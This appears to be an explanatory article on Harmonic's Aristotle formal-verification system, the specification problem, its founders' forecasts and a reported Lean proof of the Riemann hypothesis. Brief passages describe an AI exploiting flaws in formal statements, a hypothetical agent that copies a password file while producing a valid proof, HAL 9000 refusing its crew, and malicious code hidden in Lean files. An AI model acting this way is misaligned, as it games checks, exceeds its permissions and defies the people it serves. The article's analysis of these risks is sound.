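The most detailed customer account comes from the DIII-D National Fusion Facility in San Diego. EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* (2026) describes a conference abstract by a team working with General Atomics, which runs the facility. The team gave Aristotle a research paper and a 254-word prompt. In four hours, Aristotle recreated a piece of the facility's C code and wrote a Verilog version for a faster, specialized chip. It then proved on the first attempt that the two versions give bit-for-bit identical results.

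The authors also ran Aristotle on Verilog already in use in an instrument that measures the plasma. It found several rare errors, which they say could have taken days to find by hand.

This is the customer's account, and the abstract was for a workshop, so it is better evidence than a quotation in an advertisement but not an independent test. The proof shows only that the Verilog version is equivalent to the C code, so if the C code had used the wrong formula for the plasma, the Verilog version would have used it too.

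Harmonic says Aristotle found bugs at the chip company Tensordyne that appear only after 110,000 clock cycles. It also says Aristotle made LibTomMath, a C library for arithmetic with very large numbers, 31 to 38% faster and proved that the new code meets the same specification.

### What if the specification is wrong?

A proof shows that a program does what its specification requires. If the specification leaves something out, the proof will not reveal it.

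An obvious specification for a routine that sorts a list is that each number in the output must be no greater than the next. Given 3, 1, 2, 1, a correct routine returns 1, 1, 2, 3. A faulty one that drops repeated numbers returns 1, 2, 3, which is also in order, and one that always returns an empty list meets the specification too. Lean would correctly accept a proof that any of these routines meets the specification.

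The specification needs a second condition, that every number occurs as often in the output as in the input. Only 1, 1, 2, 3 meets both conditions. The missing condition is easy to spot for sorting because everyone knows what sorting is, but for an autopilot or a payment system it may be one that nobody has thought of.

The same thing happens in mathematics. Yury Kudryashov, who works at Harmonic and helps maintain Mathlib, warned users at launch that Aristotle "is happy to exploit bugs in your formalizations". If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any statement can be proved from them, so a very short proof of a hard problem is suspicious.

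Tenev accepts this point. He said on The Cognitive Revolution that Lean makes human checking unnecessary unless Lean's core has a bug or someone has set up the statement incorrectly. The closest Achim came to addressing the point in that interview was to say that machine checking frees people from verifying and lets them decide what to work on. In software, people would then still have to specify what a program must do, and that is the step where the problem arises.

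Harmonic's product, Aristotle, can help by reading a program and suggesting properties worth proving. A Tensordyne engineer says it also compares written specifications with the chip design and flags ambiguities. But suggestions based on the code can repeat its mistakes. Given the faulty sorting routine, a tool might suggest that the output never contains repeats, and Aristotle could prove this because it is true of the routine.

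The objection matters less for some kinds of work. In C, "undefined behavior" covers errors, such as reading past the end of an array, after which the language guarantees nothing about what the program does. Every C program should avoid it, so nobody has to write a new specification for each program. When engineers replace old code with a faster version, as with LibTomMath, the old code can serve as the specification. This is probably why so many of Harmonic's examples involve these two kinds of work.

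Clark Barrett, a Stanford computer scientist and co-founder of the rival company &Truth, told Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* that with testing, you never know whether you have found all the problems. A proof settles that question for one property. You still don't know whether you have listed all the properties, but that list is much shorter than a list of every possible input, and people can read and debate it.

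### Funding and competitors

Harmonic raised $75 million in September 2024, $100 million in July 2025 and $120 million in November 2025. Harmonic says its valuation rose from $325 million to $1.45 billion over the three rounds. Ribbit Capital led the last round, and Nvidia's venture capital arm is also an investor. Customers pay for what they use, without licences or a fee per user, and can run Aristotle on their own machines if their code is confidential. Harmonic did not disclose a price when it launched the C and Verilog service.

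Harmonic's direct competitors include Theorem, Axiom Math and &Truth. The larger AI companies may be a bigger threat. Five days before Harmonic's launch, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that its model Claude, in a collaboration with Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Those proofs cover the compiled code, the instructions that a processor runs. Harmonic's process starts from the C source, so it could miss an error that an ordinary C compiler introduces later.

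## What has Achim predicted about AI and its safety, and how have the predictions fared?

Achim makes bold forecasts about AI and mathematics but rarely puts a year on them, and most of the dated forecasts from Harmonic's founders are Tenev's. When asked on Sequoia Capital's podcast in 2024 when Harmonic would win the Olympiad, Achim said only "Soon", while Tenev suggested 2024. Harmonic reached a gold-medal score in 2025, a year later than Tenev suggested. Achim was right, but his answer was too vague to be easily proved wrong.

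The hosts also asked about the Millennium Prize problems, famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Tenev guessed 2026 for Navier–Stokes, which is about the equations of fluid flow, and 2029 for the Riemann hypothesis. Achim gave no year, but he had said earlier in the conversation that AI "clearly will get there" and would go on to problems much harder than Riemann.

Tenev's guess for Navier–Stokes was exactly right. OpenAI announced its solution on 8 September 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). That was also earlier than the founders had expected in the spring. The show notes of their joint interview with Summation include a forecast that the first Millennium Prize solution would come in 2027 or 2028, but it is unclear from the notes which founder made it.

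Achim's most successful forecast so far is that formal reasoning would become mainstream in mathematics. In February 2026 he told The Cognitive Revolution that this was the trend he would pick if he had to choose one, and that mathematics would never go back to being only informal. The two most famous AI results of that autumn, on Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, both came with formal proofs in Lean.

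### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all of the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that this gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. The standard estimate for the number of primes below a million is 78,628, and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate can be off by at most about 550.

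On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. He released it as a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

By Alpöge's account, he guided the approach and Claude overtook him near the end. Mathematicians long ago proved a version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. One method of proof relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at a point. For example, (x − 2)³ vanishes three times at 2. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge directed the work towards a setting that might supply one, starting from a simpler case he already understood. They ended up with a long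 chain of operations called theta lifts, each standing in for some multiplicity, and Claude suggested the chain's length. Some of the later work was in areas Alpöge did not know well, and he released the proof before he had mastered all of its mathematics.

### Is this mathematical superintelligence?

In August 2026, Achim defined mathematical superintelligence as an AI system that is better at mathematics than all humans combined. He suggested a proof of something like the Riemann hypothesis as a test. AI passed that test about three months later, or arguably as early as September, with Navier–Stokes.

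The definition is much harder to meet. Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years before Claude and Alpöge proved it together. But Alpöge is one of the humans Claude would have to outperform, and his choice of approach seems to have mattered. One proof is also weak evidence about the rest of mathematics.

Tenev's 2024 comparison with chess suggests a stricter test. People and chess programs once played better together than either did alone, but today a program would do best to ignore human advice. Nobody has shown that Claude would do best to ignore human advice in research mathematics.

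So AI has probably passed Achim's test without meeting his definition, which suggests that the test was too easy. Achim may disagree, but news coverage up to early December 2026 does not appear to include any reaction from him to the proof.

### Proofs and counterexamples

Achim said in August 2026 that AI would stay better at finding counterexamples than proofs, and that it could not yet build the theory needed to prove hard theorems.

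There is good reason to expect AI to be better at finding counterexamples than proofs. A single zero off the line would have disproved the Riemann hypothesis, and a computer can search for one, though computers had checked trillions of zeros without finding any. A proof has to cover infinitely many zeros.

The November proof does not show that Achim was wrong about this, because a true statement has no counterexample. A fair comparison would need many conjectures, some true and some false. Suppose 90 out of 100 are true, and an AI system proves 18 of those and disproves 5 of the 10 false ones. It has found more proofs than counterexamples, but it has resolved only 20% of the true conjectures, compared with 50% of the false ones. These rates are difficult to measure for open problems because nobody knows in advance which conjectures are true.

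Achim's claim about building theory has held up less well. Mathlib has about two million lines, according to Recall's *The Path to Mathematical Superintelligence* (2026), an automated summary of a TED talk by Achim. The Riemann proof is more than eight times as long and builds directly only on Mathlib, so Claude and Alpöge had to supply everything else it needed.

Much of that may be known mathematics that nobody had yet written in Lean. In February, Achim described AI models as "smashing together" techniques that mathematicians already had, and the proof could be a very elaborate example of this. But the Lean and Mathlib communities refer to "the new ideas in this proof", and Alpöge credits Claude with some of the important steps. Mathematicians will need time to work out how much of the theory is new, but it was enough to prove one of the hardest theorems anyone had asked for.

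### A theory for everything by 2030

Achim's most ambitious forecast is that by 2030 "we will have theoretical explanations for everything, basically". He argues that science advances through both better data and better reasoning, and that it is now short of people who can reason at the highest level. He expects AI to remove that limit. Physicists might then have five theories that unite general relativity, which describes gravity, with quantum mechanics, which describes very small things. They would need experiments to find out which is right, and might wait a long time for the necessary particle colliders.

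The host, Nathan Labenz, asked whether an AI trained on formal reasoning could ever have an insight like Einstein's, which overturned the accepted picture of space. Achim answered that Einstein could still state his theory rigorously in existing mathematics. He said Lean's axioms are so basic that the language can express any theory whose reasoning people can explain and check. That is a good reason to think Lean could express the next great theory, but little reason to think AI will find it.

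I think the strongest objection is that fundamental physics may already be short of data.

Physicists already have candidates for a unified theory, such as string theory and loop quantum gravity. Direct tests would probably need energies about 10^15 times higher than the largest collider can reach, and five more theories would not change that. Achim could reply that none of the existing candidates is complete, and that AI could do the kind of reasoning needed to complete one.

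The forecast will also be hard to score because Achim added, after giving the date, that he was describing where things end up "asymptotically", which could mean long after 2030.

### No more exploits or crashes

Achim has also forecast that software exploits and crashes will be gone within five years. He expects AI to turn the reasoning that programmers already do into proofs. Tenev made a milder forecast in 2024, that most new software would be verified in five to ten years because AI would make verification very cheap.

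A large fall in the number of bugs is much more plausible than bugs being "gone". Even if every new program came with a proof, the world would still run on an enormous amount of old code, all of which someone would have to verify or replace. Specifications can also leave things out, and a verified program can still crash when the hardware fails. Achim was unsure how quickly programmers would change their habits. He said in February that it would be amazing if everyone wrote in Lean, "But we'll see."

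### Who will choose the problems?

Achim expects mathematicians to stay in charge of what AI works on. In 2024 he said their job would be to decide where to direct computing power and to interpret the results and the failures. In February 2026 he called them "tastemakers". The TED talk similarly describes people as explorers, architects and question-askers.

Achim's own forecasts give one reason to doubt this. He also said in 2024 that AI would solve problems so hard that people could not write them down. If so, people could not pose them. And a system that does mathematics better than all humans combined would probably also be better at judging which questions are worth pursuing.

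Mathematicians could still keep the final say, because what is worth knowing depends partly on what people care about. But that would depend on who controls the computers. Alpöge chose the Riemann hypothesis because he had dreamed of solving it since childhood, and as an Anthropic employee he could use Claude to pursue it. A mathematician without that access might have excellent taste in problems but no computing power to work on them.

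### Trust without looking inside the model

Labenz asked whether Harmonic did interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside an AI model. Achim replied that people often want interpretability to know whether they can trust a system, and that Harmonic had "solved the trustworthiness question upfront" by having its AI write in Lean. A computer can check the result, and a reader can click through to the definition of anything they don't understand.

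The checks on the Riemann proof are a good example of what this achieves. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed four things:

1. The statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the version in Mathlib.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared them.
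4. The proof is valid. Several separately written checkers accepted it, and two of these come with their own proofs that they cannot accept a false one, assuming standard set theory.

Sutherland (2026) also reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, which Achim had named in February as the basis for Aristotle's proofs.

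None of this required anyone to look inside Claude, so Achim is right that people can trust a proof without understanding the model that wrote it. In the TED talk, he contrasted machine checking with the years mathematicians spent on Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. The Riemann proof took a day, although the first item on the list still needed people.

Achim estimated in the talk that an AI model could produce a proof in four hours and that an expert might need up to an hour to check it. At that rate, 10,000 copies of the model would keep 2,500 experts busy around the clock. According to Recall, he put the number of qualified mathematicians at only a few thousand.

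Lean solved the problem of trust, but it did not make the proof easy to understand. Achim had imagined a proof of 100,000 pages in the thought experiment behind Harmonic. The real argument came to more than 250,000 pages when Alpöge had it written out in prose. Five days after the release there was already a version with only 76,000 lines of Lean, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed by computer, so the proof may quickly become easier to follow.

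The TED talk also contains a reason to value human checking. Reviewers found a gap in Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and repairing it gave Wiles some of the most important insights of his life.

### AI that can act

A proof is evidence about a theorem, not about how the model behaves. For example, a company might give an AI agent access to its computers and ask it to verify a program. If the agent returned a correct proof but also copied a file of passwords along the way, Lean would still accept the proof.

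Tenev said on The Cognitive Revolution that he would like Aristotle to run a spacecraft one day, as a benevolent version of HAL 9000, the computer that kills most of the crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. "A safe HAL 9000 sounds great," Achim said. But proving all of HAL's calculations correct would not have stopped it from refusing to open the ship's doors to an astronaut.

When Labenz asked directly whether the founders worried about safety, Tenev answered and Achim added nothing. Tenev said he was not very worried yet, because Aristotle could only output Lean files and could not send requests to someone's email account. He expected the first dangers from AI to look like cybersecurity incidents, and said Harmonic would have to take safety much more seriously once it connected the model to the outside world. He also hoped to learn from the mistakes of companies closer to the danger.

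Limiting what a model can do is a sensible precaution, but a Lean file can still do harm because it can contain code that runs when someone compiles it. The people who verified the Riemann proof therefore ran their final checks on an inert copy, where any malicious code in the original could not interfere.

Aristotle also does more now than it did in February. On its product page, *Aristotle*, Harmonic offers to check customers' software on every commit, or each time a programmer saves a change to the shared code. This gives Aristotle more contact with the outside world than a tool that only receives mathematics problems, though it does not mean Aristotle can act freely on customers' systems.

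Achim's other public talks treat safety mainly as a matter of correctness. In the TED talk, he warns that AI could absorb human biases from its training and that people could become unable to tell true results from false ones. TED Talks Daily's *The path to mathematical superintelligence* presents formal verification as the solution to hallucination. SoS-VO's *From Gold Medals to Guaranteed Reasoning*, the abstract of a keynote by Achim, mentions uses "where guarantees of correctness are essential". None of these descriptions mentions the danger of a capable model acting against its users' wishes.

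Formal proof could help with part of that danger. Engineers could prove, for example, that the software around a model never lets it open a network connection. Writing a specification is much harder for a model that has to use the network and should do only what its users would want.
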